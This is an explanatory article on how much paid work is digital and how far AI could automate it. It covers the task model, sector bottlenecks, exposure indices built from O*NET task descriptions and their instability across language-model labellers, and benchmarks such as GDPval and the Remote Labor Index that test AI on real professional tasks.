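# Automation of digital knowledge work and the parts of the economy it limits

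## What digital knowledge work is and what it means for a sector to be limited by it

Digital knowledge work is work that a person can do entirely through a computer and whose inputs and outputs are information. Examples include writing software, drafting a contract and translating a manual, but not wiring a house or examining a patient. The category matters because large language models, AI systems that read and write text and code and can operate a computer, handle this kind of material. Economists who study these systems want to know how much paid work falls into the category and how much more the economy would produce if that work became cheap. These amounts can differ widely, because a sector may use a lot of digital work but produce no more when that work costs almost nothing if something else limits its output.

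### Three jobs: translator, doctor, electrician

Most research on the subject starts from tasks, the units of work that make up a job, such as drafting a contract or connecting a circuit breaker. The standard American inventory of jobs and tasks is O*NET, a database sponsored by the US Department of Labor. It covers 923 occupations and includes more than 19,000 task statements.

Translation is close to a fully digital job. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' profile *Interpreters and Translators*, translators work in offices or remotely with written text, which they usually receive and submit electronically. Interpreters work with speech or sign language, often in a courtroom or a hospital. Official statistics combine the two into one occupation, with about 73,900 jobs in 2025, which is less digital than translation alone. O*NET's *Interpreters and Translators* lists both proofreading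 translations and travelling with tourists among the occupation's tasks, and 80% of respondents report face-to-face discussions every day.

Doctors' work is partly digital, and the share varies a lot by specialty. *National Comparison of Ambulatory Physician Electronic Health Record Use Across Specialties* (Holmgren, Sinsky and colleagues, 2024) analysed software logs from 200,081 American physicians who see outpatients. For every eight hours of scheduled appointments, these doctors spent an average of 5.8 hours active in the electronic record, including 2.3 hours writing documentation. The average was 8.4 hours for infectious disease specialists and 2.5 for anaesthesiologists. The figure can exceed eight because about two fifths of the record time fell outside clinic hours. *Quantifying and Visualizing Emergency Physician Workflow* (Henreid, Ioannides and colleagues, 2026), a much smaller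 study, followed 20 emergency physicians at one hospital for one shift each in 2019. The median physician spent 34.1% of the shift at a computer and 26.9% with patients.

Only part of that computer time is digital knowledge work. A doctor types a note about a swollen abdomen at a computer, but the note depends on someone having pressed on the abdomen in the examination room. Time at a screen therefore probably overstates how much of a doctor's work could be done by a system that has access only to what is on the screen.

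Electricians do mostly physical work. Most of the 21 tasks in O*NET's *Electricians* profile involve handling wires, pipes and tools, and 96% of respondents use their hands continually or almost continually. Electricians also do some desk work, such as estimating costs, keeping records and ordering supplies. These tasks score 68 for importance, compared with 91 for running conduit and pulling wires through it. Even if a language model did all of the paperwork, nearly all of the wiring would remain to be done.

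### How tasks go to people or machines

Economists commonly describe this division of labour with the task model. Restrepo (2023), in *Automation*, gives the example of producing a car, which requires designing it, procuring the parts, assembling them and welding them. Each task goes to whichever worker or machine does it at the lowest cost.

A machine takes over a task when its cost per unit of finished work is lower than the worker's. If a worker earns a wage *w* per hour and completes *ψ* units in that hour, each unit costs *w*/*ψ*. The median interpreter or translator earned $28.93 an hour in May 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. If a translator at that wage translates 500 words an hour (an assumed speed), each word costs about 5.8 cents. Software that delivers the same quality would take over the work if it cost one cent a word, including the time someone spends checking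 it, but not if correcting its drafts brought the total to seven cents.

Automation here means that a machine does a task that a person did before. It has two opposing effects. The person loses the task, which Restrepo calls the displacement effect, and the task becomes cheaper, which is the productivity effect. Their relative size depends on how much money the machine saves. If the software in the example cost five cents a word, it would still displace the translator, but the buyer would save less than a cent a word. Economists use the term "so-so technologies" for machines like this, which displace about as many workers as a much better machine would but add little to output.

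Much useful technology automates nothing in this sense. *Tasks at Work* (Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo, 2025), a later review of the task model, distinguishes automation from technology that makes workers more productive at tasks they keep, from improvements to existing machines, and from the creation of new tasks. A single product can do several of these. For example, translation software that writes drafts for a translator automates the drafting and also creates the task of revising its drafts, which hardly existed before.

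The model makes simplifications that matter for language models. It treats a machine and a worker as perfect substitutes within a narrow task, although some customers may prefer to deal with a person. It also assigns tasks one at a time. *Chaining tasks, redefining work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can fail when AI carries out several neighbouring steps in a row, because a firm may then do better to leave a middle step to AI even if a person has the advantage at that step. *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* (Garicano, Li and Wu) points out that labour markets price whole jobs, so what happens to an occupation depends partly on how costly it is to split its tasks apart.

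These complications are one reason to be careful with the word "exposure". A job's exposure is an estimate of how much of its work AI could do or speed up. A highly exposed worker might lose the job or might keep it and get more done, and it is impossible to tell which from the estimate alone.

### How much work people can do remotely

Research on working from home gives a first estimate of how much work any system with only a computer and an internet connection could do in principle, since a job that a person can do entirely from home is usually done through a computer.

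The best-known estimate comes from Dingel and Neiman's *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?* (2020), from the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic. Using O*NET's surveys of working conditions, they chose fifteen conditions that would rule out working from home, such as most respondents working outdoors every day, or handling and moving objects being very important. They classified an occupation as impossible to do from home if it met any of these conditions, and as possible otherwise. After weighting by employment, they found that 37% of US jobs could be done entirely at home. Those jobs pay better than average and accounted for 46% of wages. The share of jobs that could be done at home was about 80% in professional, scientific and technical services, 25% in health care and social assistance, and 4% in hotels and restaurants.

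Dingel and Neiman describe the 37% as an upper bound because their rules account for what clearly prevents working from home, but not for what only makes it difficult. Under these rules, 98% of the country's 8.8 million teachers could work from home. Reclassifying the teachers as unable to do so would lower the total by about six percentage points. The rules also misclassify some occupations by Dingel and Neiman's own judgement, counting childcare workers as able to work from home and travel agents as unable.

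Matthew Barnett, writing for the research group Epoch AI, looked at tasks instead. Barnett had GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, label every task in O*NET according to whether a person could do it remotely, and checked a small random selection by hand. About 34% of tasks passed. But in only 13% of occupations were all five of the most important tasks remote, and looking at just the top three raised this to 18%. (Barnett used the 34% to argue that automating all remote work would at least double US GDP.)

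The 34% and the 37% look like two measurements of the same thing, and they are not. One is a share of task descriptions and the other a share of people's jobs. The real disagreement is between 37% of jobs and 13% of occupations, and several things contribute to it:

- Dingel and Neiman weighted occupations by the number of people in them. Barnett's 13% counts occupations, so a rare one matters as much as a common one.
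- The tests lean in opposite directions. An occupation passes Dingel and Neiman's unless something disqualifies it, whereas Barnett's requires five separate tasks to pass.
- The purposes differ, and this is the explanation that Barnett favours. In a pandemic, a lesson over video counts as teaching, because the alternative is no lesson. Barnett wanted to know which tasks an AI agent could soon do by controlling a computer, and by that standard much of what a teacher does in a classroom stays out of reach.

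Although 13% is low, it is far higher than it would be if remote tasks were spread evenly across occupations. The probability that five out of five tasks were remote would then be 0.34 to the fifth power, or about 0.5%. Remote tasks are therefore concentrated in certain occupations. Some people do almost nothing else, while a much larger group does a few remote tasks alongside work that requires them to be physically present.

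The 34% share of tasks also can't be read as 34% of working time, because a task that an accountant does hourly counts the same as one that comes up once a year. *Measuring the Intensive Margin of Work* (Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026) tries to correct for this by using survey answers on how often workers perform each of 12,495 O*NET tasks to estimate each task's share within its occupation. Reading those shares as time requires assuming that all tasks in an occupation take equally long each time. That is clearly false for many jobs, but the shares are still a better measure of time than a count of tasks.

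It seems reasonable to estimate that around a third of American work tasks are digital, that a smaller share of occupations consist almost entirely of such tasks, and that these occupations pay more than most. These figures describe where the work can happen and don't measure whether AI can do it well.

### Capability, cost, adoption and output

Discussions of AI and the economy often conflate four questions: whether AI can do a task, whether it does so more cheaply than a person, whether firms adopt it, and whether the sector then produces more. The answer to one question can be yes while the answer to the next is no.

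If an AI system can accurately draft the notes a doctor writes after each appointment from a recording of the conversation, it is capable of the task, but it may not save money. The hospital pays for the software and for the time the doctor spends reading and correcting each draft, and for short notes that time could cancel out the saving. If the system does save money, the hospital still has to buy it, connect it to its records and persuade its doctors to use it, which may take years or never happen.

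Even full adoption may not let doctors see more patients. Holmgren and colleagues measured 2.3 hours of documentation for every eight hours of appointments, so a system that halved this work would save a bit over an hour. Doctors do some of it in the evening, so part of the saving would be free time for them, which is valuable but adds no appointments. They could use the rest to see more patients only if the clinic also had enough nurses and examination rooms.

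*We Won’t be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models an economy with artificial general intelligence, meaning that computers can perform all economically valuable work given enough computing power. Even then, it may make sense to leave some of that work to people, because computing power is finite at any moment and may be more valuable for other tasks.

### Bottlenecks

A sector's bottleneck is the input whose scarcity now limits its output. Adding more of that input would raise output more than adding more of any other.

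Imagine a firm that builds houses. Each house needs one set of plans and one building crew for a year. The firm has finished plans for 30 houses and crews for ten. Its output is the smaller of the two numbers:

houses per year = min(plans, crews) = min(30, 10) = 10

If AI makes plans almost free and the firm draws up 300 sets, it still builds only ten houses, because it doesn't have enough builders for more. One more crew would let it build an eleventh. The firm saves what it used to pay for plans and may pass some of the savings on to buyers, but it gains nothing from having more plans.

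The bottleneck can also move. If the firm found 40 crews, the 30 sets of plans would become the constraint, and cheap design work would become very valuable. So whether digital work limits a sector depends on how much the sector has of everything else, and this can change without any change in the AI. The example is extreme because it assumes plans cannot replace builders at all. In practice, better plans might let a firm use more factory-made parts and fewer hours on site, in which case more design work would raise output somewhat. How easily one input can replace another is an empirical question, and the answer differs by sector.

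Economists use a related term, "weak link", for an essential task that doing more of other tasks cannot make up for. Both plans and crews are weak links in the example, since no house gets built without either, but only the crews are the bottleneck. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, gives an example from research, where computers invert matrices extremely fast but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. Jones concludes that growth will accelerate only once machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links.

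Restrepo uses "bottleneck" in a long-run sense that is closer to a weak link. Work is a bottleneck if the economy cannot keep growing without either more of it or an unlimited rise in its value. Examples include producing energy, logistics and advancing science. Work is "supplementary" if the economy could grow indefinitely while the amount of it stayed fixed, as with customer support, design and literature. Restrepo offers these examples only as illustrations, and one could argue with several of them. Both lists contain work that people do largely at a computer, so we cannot tell whether more of a task would raise output just because it is digital.

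The more practical way to tell whether digital knowledge work limits a particular sector today is to look at where work is waiting to be done. A builder with many unused plans does not need a faster architect. If a software company has a long list of features that customers want but nobody has had time to write, it probably needs more programming, and cheap digital work could raise its output directly.

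## Estimating exposure from descriptions of tasks

AI systems cannot necessarily do every task that a person can do through a computer. To estimate how much work AI could take over or speed up, economists build exposure indices. They compare written descriptions of work, usually O*NET's, with an account of what machines can do, and turn the result into a score for each occupation. They do not test machines on the work itself. The methods differ mainly in the source of the account of what machines can do, which may be experts, patents, research results or, since 2023, the judgement of a language model.

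### Four methods from before ChatGPT

*GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023), the study behind most current indices, describes the earlier methods it drew on. The best known is from Carl Frey and Michael Osborne's *The Future of Employment* (2017). Experts labelled the automation potential of a set of O*NET occupations they felt confident about, and a statistical classifier learned from these examples to give every other occupation a probability of automation. Frey and Osborne concluded that 47% of US employment was at high risk, and the National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2025) calls their study extraordinarily highly cited. The method needs few human judgements, but an expert's error about one occupation can spread to others that resemble it.

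Michael Webb (2020) used patents instead of experts. He compared the text of patents with the text of job tasks, and gave a task a high score if many patents described something similar. For instance, patents on spotting defects in images would raise the score of a task such as inspecting products for defects. Webb produced separate scores for robots, software and AI, each from 1 to 100. Patents show what inventors were working on, but not whether the inventions worked or anyone bought them.

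Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans (2018) started from human abilities instead of tasks. O*NET rates how much each occupation relies on abilities such as understanding speech or manual dexterity. Felten and colleagues linked areas of AI progress to these abilities, then gave higher scores to occupations that depend more on the abilities where AI had advanced. The scores are relative, so they can show that one occupation is more exposed than another, but not what share of either job AI could do.

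Erik Brynjolfsson, Tom Mitchell and Daniel Rock (2018) wrote a rubric for judging whether a work activity has the properties that machine learning needs. They scored activities against it and combined the results into a score for each occupation. These scores differ little between occupations. In the sample of 750 occupations that Eloundou and colleagues matched, they ranged from 2.60 to 3.55, with a standard deviation of 0.18.

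### The halving test

Eloundou and colleagues kept the idea of a rubric but wrote theirs specifically for language models. For each task, the question is whether AI could at least halve the time that a worker of average expertise needs, with no loss of quality. Quality counts as equivalent if the person who receives the work would not notice or care that the worker had used AI. There are three main labels:

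- E0, no exposure: the language model cannot halve the time, or it makes the result worse. Tasks that require a lot of human interaction, such as in-person demonstrations, also belong here.
- E1, direct exposure: a chatbot such as ChatGPT can halve the time on its own. Examples include writing and editing text or code, translating, and summarising medium-length documents.
- E2, exposure through added software: the chatbot alone may not halve the time, but it is easy to imagine software built on it that would, such as a tool that searches a firm's own records.

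A separate label, E3, marks tasks that need image capabilities, such as reading scanned documents. Eloundou and colleagues merge it with E2 in all their analyses.

Labellers using the rubric assume the technology of early 2023, a language model that handles only text, takes in about 2,000 words at a time and has no facts from the past year unless the user supplies them. Both people and GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, applied the rubric. GPT-4 labelled all 19,265 O*NET tasks and was given each task's occupation. The human labellers were the researchers themselves and contractors experienced in reviewing OpenAI's models. They mostly labelled 2,087 broader activities, often without knowing the occupation. This caused some odd results, because an activity such as "Execute sales or other financial transactions" covers both a casino cashier who cashes cheques at a window and an online merchant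 who emails confirmations.

The labels can then be combined into a score for an occupation in three ways. The lower bound is E1 alone. The upper bound is E1 + E2, which assumes that all the imagined software exists. Most later studies use E1 + 0.5·E2, where the half weight allows for the extra investment the software would require.

Take an invented occupation, the manager of a small block of flats, with ten tasks:

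| Task | Label |
|---|---|
| Write advertisements for vacant flats | E1 |
| Draft letters to tenants | E1 |
| Summarise inspection notes for the owner | E1 |
| Answer tenants' questions from the building's records | E2 |
| Compare rents with current local listings | E2 |
| Explain the month's spending from the accounts system | E2 |
| Enter amounts from scanned invoices | E3, counted as E2 |
| Show flats to prospective tenants | E0 |
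| Inspect flats for damage | E0 |
| Meet contractors at the building | E0 |

If every task counts equally, three tenths of the tasks are E1 and four tenths are E2:

E1 = 30%

E1 + 0.5·E2 = 30% + 0.5 × 40% = 50%

E1 + E2 = 30% + 40% = 70%

The same job is therefore 30%, 50% or 70% exposed, depending on how much weight the software gets. These figures do not measure how much of the manager's time AI would save. If the ten tasks took equal time and AI exactly halved the time for each exposed task, it would save 15% of working time with the chatbot alone and 35% with all the software.

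Eloundou and colleagues also often give double weight to the tasks that O*NET classifies as core. If the core tasks here are the three E0 tasks, the letters, and the tenants' questions, the middle score falls from 50% to 43%, and the manager is no longer in the group with at least half of their tasks exposed.

The shares that Eloundou and colleagues published in 2023 are still widely quoted. About 15% of US tasks were E1, and between 47% and 56% were either E1 or E2. Using the middle sum, about 80% of workers were in occupations with at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and 19% were in occupations with at least half exposed. With the human labels, the share of workers with more than half of their tasks exposed was 3% for E1 alone and up to 49% for E1 + E2. Exposure tended to rise with pay. Interpreters and translators had the highest E1 score from human labellers, at 76.5%, while 34 occupations,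 including roofers' helpers and dishwashers, had no exposed tasks by any measure. These figures are best read as a historical record, because the technology they describe is now several generations old.

### Later indices

In 2023, Gmyrek, Berg and Bescond of the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work, extended the method beyond the United States. They scored an international list of occupations and combined the scores with national employment data. *Measuring AI's Economic Reach* (Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga, 2026) reports that the ILO index put 5.5% of employment in high-income countries at risk of automation, compared with 0.4% in low-income countries. In every income group, more jobs could benefit from AI assistance than could be automated.

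Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga's own index addresses a different weakness, which is that a single exposure score mixes up whether AI can do the thinking, whether the task needs a body, and whether rules allow AI to be involved. Their index scores these three separately, each from 0 to 4. Cognitive complexity runs from self-evident work, through following a procedure and using judgement in context, to expert synthesis and discovery. Deployment difficulty runs from purely digital work to real-time physical coordination. Regulation runs from no restriction to acts that only a person can perform, such as giving sworn testimony.

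They also split O*NET's tasks into smaller activities. "Diagnose and repair heating systems" becomes a diagnosis, which they count as digital, and a physical repair. Three language models labelled all 23,850 activities, reconsidered their disagreements after seeing one another's reasoning, and settled most of them by majority. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga then weighted the activities by employment and by estimated time. Applying the three conditions one after another gives:

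| Condition | Share of US labour time |
|---|---|
| Requires contextual judgement or less, which they consider within AI's cognitive reach | 93.7% |
| Also purely digital | 44.7% |
| Also free of professional and legal barriers | 40.2% |

The paper's headline figure of 40.2% is the share that remains after applying all three conditions, and is easily mistaken for the larger share within AI's cognitive reach. Physical work accounts for nearly all of the difference between the two. Counting expert synthesis and discovery as within reach too would add only about four points to the 44.7%, because little labour time goes to digital work of that kind.

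Regulation removes just 4.5 points, but this depends heavily on the question asked, which was whether a rule prevents a licensed professional from using AI to help, not whether it prevents AI from doing the task alone. A doctor who uses AI to interpret a scan still makes the diagnosis, so the licence is usually no obstacle. This framing is reasonable for estimating time savings, but replacing the professional would run into many more legal barriers.

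There are two other reasons to treat the 40.2% with caution. The paper describes all of this work as within current reach, but its timeline puts only 16.2% of labour time in the "now" category and dates the full 40.2% to about a year later. Splitting tasks also assumes that thinking can be separated from collecting information, but someone has to inspect a heating system, for example, before the diagnosis can be done digitally. This assumption may help explain why Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga classify 48.9% of labour time as purely digital, well above the 37% of jobs that Dingel and Neiman found people could do from home.

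Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, kept the halving test but updated the technology. Their rubric assumes a chatbot that can plan, browse the web and use office software through the worker's own accounts, but has no custom connections to company systems. Seven openly available language models labelled each task. The models were given relevant news, research and facts about working conditions, and were instructed to break the task into steps and base the label on the step that takes the most time. Compared with the 2023 labels, a version of the new labels that also draws on records of actual AI use raises the exposure score for paralegals from 0.53 to 0.86 and for market research analysts from 0.50 to 0.89. It lowers the score for general paediatricians from 0.48 to 0.05 and for court reporters from 0.96 to 0.21.

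### How far the indices agree

Changes of that size raise the question of whether the indices measure the same thing. Eloundou and colleagues found that the earlier indices and wages together explained about 60% to 73% of the variation in their own scores. Webb's software score and the machine-learning rubric were positively associated with their scores. The ability-based score was mostly unrelated, while Frey and Osborne's probabilities and Webb's robot score tended to be negatively associated after controlling for the other measures. According to Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga, a 2026 comparison of seven leading indices by Gimbel, Kendall and Kulsakdinun found that the indices agreed least about the most exposed occupations.

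Defenders can reply that some of this disagreement is appropriate, because an index of exposure to robots should rank jobs differently from an index of exposure to chatbots. A study's findings also don't always depend on which index it uses. *AI and Jobs* (2025), from the Economic Innovation Group, a US think tank, analysed employment with five exposure measures from four papers and got similar findings with each.

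Both points seem right, but they may have a simple explanation. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga found that knowing only whether a task involved any physical interaction let them predict with 81% accuracy whether GPT-4 had labelled it E0 in 2023. Adding cognitive complexity or regulation did not improve the prediction. Much of the 2023 index therefore reflects the divide between desk work and physical work. Indices that share this divide will often give similar results for the whole labour market, but their agreement is little help in comparing two desk jobs, such as paralegal and accountant.

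### Language models as labellers

Most new indices use language models to label tasks because human labelling is slow and expensive, but the labels can depend on which model is used. Yin, Vu and Persico (2026), in *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, gave the same rubric and tasks to three leading language models and found that average exposure differed by a factor of 3.6. For some pairs of models, the labels matched on only 57% of tasks. Switching models also changed an estimate of AI's effect on county employment from significantly negative to positive but insignificant.

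Henseke, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Nine Raters, One Index*, found an even wider range in Britain. They had nine language models rate 44 kinds of work activity in 25 occupational groups, and weighted the ratings by how important workers said each activity was in their own jobs. The share of British jobs scoring above 0.5 ranged from under 0.1% to 38%, depending only on which model rated the activities.

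The best defence of these estimates is that the ranking of jobs varies much less between raters than the level of exposure does. Rank correlations between Henseke and colleagues' nine raters ran from 0.74 to 0.92, where 1 means identical order. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026), which scores tasks by how feasible it would be to train AI on them through trial and reward, reports correlations of 0.965 and 0.971 between its main labeller and two others. *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams* (2025) examined cases where language models disagreed and found that the different labels usually reflected defensible readings of the rubric. Human and GPT-4 labels also differ in Eloundou and colleagues' data, where they matched 81% of the time on whether a task was E1. Humans and GPT-4 each gave that label to about 15% of tasks, so random labelling at the same rates would match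 about 75% of the time.

These scores are fairly good evidence for ranking occupations but poor evidence for statements such as "a quarter of jobs are highly exposed". Averaging over several language models helps with the ranking. In Henseke and colleagues' data, it raised reliability from 0.75 for one rater to 0.96 for nine. Averaging cannot remove an error that all the models share, and they may well share some, since their training data probably includes the same articles about which jobs AI will change.

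### The half weight and the cut-off

Some of the instability comes from the formula. Mouchel and colleagues counted the US workers in occupations with exposure above 0.5 while changing only the weight on tasks that need added software or image capabilities. The table gives the number of workers in millions, using the version of their index that draws on no data about AI use:

| Weight on E2 and E3 | GPT-4's labels from 2023 | Mouchel and colleagues' labels |
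|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 | 13.9 |
| 0.5 | 36.2 | 39.0 |
| 1 | 74.1 | 48.7 |

With the 2023 labels, the count can vary more than thirteenfold even when people agree about what AI can do. The range is narrower for the new labels because the newer language models put only 12% to 24% of tasks in the software and image categories, compared with 41% in 2023. Mouchel and colleagues argue that data cannot determine the right weight, because the weight represents how much unrealised potential should count as exposure today.

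Henseke and colleagues estimated the weight using data on which workers reported using AI. The estimate was below 0.5 for most of their raters and about a third for their main one, but an index with the estimated weight predicted use no better than one with 0.5. They also raised the time saving required for exposure from a quarter to a half, which cut the share of jobs scoring above 0.5 from 29% to 4% but left the order of jobs nearly the same. So the half weight does little harm if the index is used only to rank jobs, and not to measure how many are exposed.

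### Predicting use and employment

If exposure scores are informative, people in highly exposed jobs should use AI more, and they do, to a moderate degree. In a pair of British workers where only one reports using AI, that worker has the higher score on Henseke and colleagues' index about 72% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

The 2023 scores also correlate with how much people use Anthropic's Claude for an occupation's tasks, at 0.64 across 756 occupations. Some of that correlation is built in because, as Mouchel and colleagues point out, the measure of Claude use assigns zero to any task that the 2023 index labelled E0. Among the tasks that the 2023 index counted as exposed, its scores were barely better than chance at separating those with recorded use from those without, while the newer labels did somewhat better.

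An index may be sound even if it does not match records of use. A lawyer may use a specialist product that does not appear in Claude's data, and people use AI for tasks where it saves far less than half the time. Records of use also have their own biases. Yin and Ogut (2026) found that adjusting such records to match the mix of occupations in the US workforce shrank estimates based on them by 42% to 93%.

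Exposure estimates have a weaker record of predicting employment. The National Academies found that employment in accounting, bookkeeping, payroll and tax preparation grew by 19% in the seven years after Frey and Osborne's paper gave them automation probabilities of 97% or more. Datamation (2025) reported that in October 2025 researchers at Yale's Budget Lab found no clear relationship between exposure and changes in US employment or unemployment.

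Defenders of exposure scores usually say that the scores were never forecasts of job losses. This is a fair defence of the index by Eloundou and colleagues, who say explicitly that they do not predict when or whether firms will adopt the technology, and whose scores do not distinguish helping a worker from replacing one. It is less convincing for Frey and Osborne, who wrote that high-risk occupations were "likely to be substituted by computer capital relatively soon".

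Even where exposure and employment move together, it is hard to know why. Henseke and colleagues found that after 2022, British job advertisements fell more in exposed occupations, whichever of nine language models they used to score exposure. When they allowed jobs that people can do remotely to follow a separate trend, the relationship between exposure and advertisements became significantly positive for seven of the nine models. Exposed jobs are mostly desk jobs, and many things besides AI have affected desk jobs since the pandemic.

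### Old task lists, task weights and old technology

O*NET's descriptions can lag far behind actual work. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga note that version 30.1 still lists developing film in a darkroom among photographers' skills and pasting up layouts among graphic designers' tasks. They argue that the lists are still usable because outdated physical tasks make AI's reach look smaller than it is, so any error is on the cautious side. This is true of darkrooms, but not of occupations where software has already taken over a listed task, because the index then counts a saving that firms have already made.

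Some evidence suggests that slow updating matters less than expected. In Henseke and colleagues' index, which relies on workers' own reports, average exposure in Britain rose by 4.5 percentile points between 2017 and 2023–24. Almost all of the rise came from people moving into different occupations rather than from changes in what the jobs involved. But the survey asks about a fixed list of general activities that covers only about a third of working hours, so it could easily miss new kinds of work.

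Weighting tasks equally is a more serious problem for any individual occupation. If the manager of the flats spends 60% of the week on showings, inspections and contractors, 30% on the E2 tasks and 10% on the E1 tasks, the middle score is 25% rather than 50%. Eloundou and colleagues reply that weighting by O*NET's importance ratings did not significantly change their overall findings, although they concede that barbers appear fairly exposed without those weights. But important tasks may take little time, and errors that cancel out across the economy can still be large for one job. Mouchel and colleagues use Bouquet and Sheffi's estimates of how often workers do each task, which is probably better even though those estimates rest on rough assumptions.

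The 2023 scores also reflect what the technology could do in 2023. Reviewing photographs of damaged property was rated E0 for a system that could read only text, but current systems can process images. Several capabilities that the original rubric assigned to future software, such as looking up recent facts or summarising long documents, are now standard in chatbots. Yet researchers still use the old scores. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (November 2026), a study of working conditions, uses GPT-4's labels as its main measure of exposure to language models, alongside an ability-based index from 2021.

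Using an old index keeps results comparable across studies, and a score made before AI was widely adopted cannot be influenced by that adoption. But researchers who want a current figure can re-score tasks cheaply. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga say repeating their whole classification would cost less than $100. Dominski and Lee (2025) built a score that changes as AI capabilities advance.

Changes in the scores are harder to interpret. Mouchel and colleagues had seven language models score tasks using the 2026 rubric. The average score was 0.47 when the models saw only the task and the occupation, and 0.31 when they also saw the added evidence and were told to find the slowest step. GPT-4's average in 2023 was 0.35, so measured exposure either rose by a third or fell by a tenth, depending on which new average is used, over three years in which AI improved greatly. Both new averages came from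 the same models and rubric, so the gap between them comes from what the researchers gave the models to read and how they told them to reason.

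## Testing AI on work that people are paid for

Exposure scores are based on descriptions of work. A more direct method is to give an AI system a task that a professional has been paid to do, and have someone who knows the field compare the results. Several groups have built tests like this since 2025. The best scores range from under 8% to 74%, and much of that spread comes from differences in the tasks and in how success is measured.

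### How a test is built

OpenAI designed GDPval to test AI on office work across the American economy. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, began with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. In each sector they picked the mainly digital occupations with the largest total pay, counting an occupation as mainly digital if GPT-4o classified at least 60% of its O*NET tasks as digital. This gave 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, or 1,320 in all, based on their own work. Each task has a request, often some reference files, and a professional's finished work, which takes about seven hours on average to produce. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer has to prepare a quote for a client. The files include a spreadsheet of prices, but the relevant World Health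 Organization standards have to be found on the web.

For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) mostly bought old projects from freelancers, paying an average of $41 each. A project consists of the client's brief, the files that came with it, and what the freelancer delivered. The 240 projects originally took an average of 28.9 hours and cost $633, with medians of 11.5 hours and $200. In one project, the client wanted a 3D model of a set of earbuds and five animations of their features, based on photographs. The freelancer reported spending 60 hours on it.

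Brand and Burnham (2026, *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*) think the Remote Labor Index is more realistic than GDPval because it uses real commissions. But neither test is a fair sample of remote work. For the Remote Labor Index, Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that involve dealing with other people, projects whose results take time to judge (such as improving a website's search ranking), and anything evaluators could not easily inspect in a web browser, which ruled out back-end programming. The remaining projects cover 23 of the 64 categories of work on Upwork, the freelance platform, and lean towards design, video, audio and 3D models. GDPval leaves out tasks that need proprietary software, personal data, a lot of unwritten knowledge or communication with other people.

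Graders also judge the work differently in the two tests. In GDPval, an expert from the same occupation sees the request and ranks two pieces of work without knowing which one came from the AI. The AI wins, ties or loses each comparison. A comparison takes over an hour, so experts have graded only a subset of 220 tasks. On the Remote Labor Index, evaluators use the freelancer's work as a reference to decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as the commissioned work, and whether it meets the brief as well as the freelancer's. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

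Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed marking schemes and found them inadequate, especially for design, where work could meet every listed requirement and still look unprofessional.

### Scores from 2025 to late 2026

When GDPval came out in September 2025, the top-scoring model was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. Experts rated its work as good as or better than a human professional's in 47.6% of comparisons. By February 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74%, with 60% wins and 14% ties.

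Because ties count as successes, an AI that is as good as the professional would score above 50%. If 14% of comparisons are ties, two equally good workers would each win 43% and score 57%. GPT-5.2 Pro scored well above that, with experts preferring its work in 60% of comparisons and the professional's in 26%. These judgements are somewhat noisy, as two experts looking at the same pair agreed only 71% of the time.

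Scores on the Remote Labor Index started much lower. In October 2025, the best agent (an AI system that works through many steps using software tools) completed 2.5% of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports later results from the test, which the Center runs with the company Scale AI. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 4.2%. In July 2026, GPT-5.5 reached 6.3%, Claude Opus 4.8 reached 8.3% and Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8%.

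Counted in projects, the record rose from 6 to 10 to 38 out of 240. The rise from 6 to 10 could easily be luck, but the rise to 38 is far too large for that. If the projects were a random sample of similar work, Fable 5's true rate could still be anywhere from about 12% to 21%, because the test is small.

Scores on several newer tests are spread across the range between these two. APEX-Agents, from the company Mercor, covers investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) covers technical and professional fields such as chip design, cybersecurity and law. Epoch AI has models attempt its own staff's work. *ORGWorld* (Wong, 2026) has an agent work through a full day at a simulated company, and *SWE-CoWork* (Xuan, 2026) gives an agent a programming assignment in a simulated engineering organisation.

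| Test | Work | What the score counts | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 1,320 office tasks, about 7 hours each | Comparisons where an expert rates the AI's work at least equal to a professional's | 74% (February 2026) |
| Remote Labor Index | 240 freelance projects, about 29 hours each | Projects a client would accept that meet the brief as well as the freelancer's | 15.8% (July 2026) |
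| APEX-Agents | 480 tasks in three professions, about 2 hours each | Success against a list of criteria, checked by an AI grader | 30% (February 2026) |
| Epoch's staff tasks | 11 tasks in five areas | Criteria met, averaged over tasks | 65% (October 2026) |
| SWE-CoWork | 101 programming assignments | Assignments completed in full | Under 8% (November 2026) |
| GDPx | 206 tasks in 11 fields | Depends on the field; all or nothing in law and finance | 19.3% (November 2026) |
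| ORGWorld | 56 simulated workdays | Days with every duty done and no prohibited action | 69.6% (December 2026) |

These percentages can't be compared directly across benchmarks, because the same model could score 65% on Epoch's tasks and 16% on the Remote Labor Index.

### Length, visual output and tools

The freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index take about four times as long as the tasks in GDPval, but this doesn't appear to explain the gap between the two sets of results. When the Center for AI Safety grouped the freelance projects by the hours freelancers reported, success rates were flat or rose slightly as projects got longer. In programming, by contrast, AI tends to fail more often on tasks that take people longer, and some researchers summarise a model's ability as the length of task it can reliably complete.

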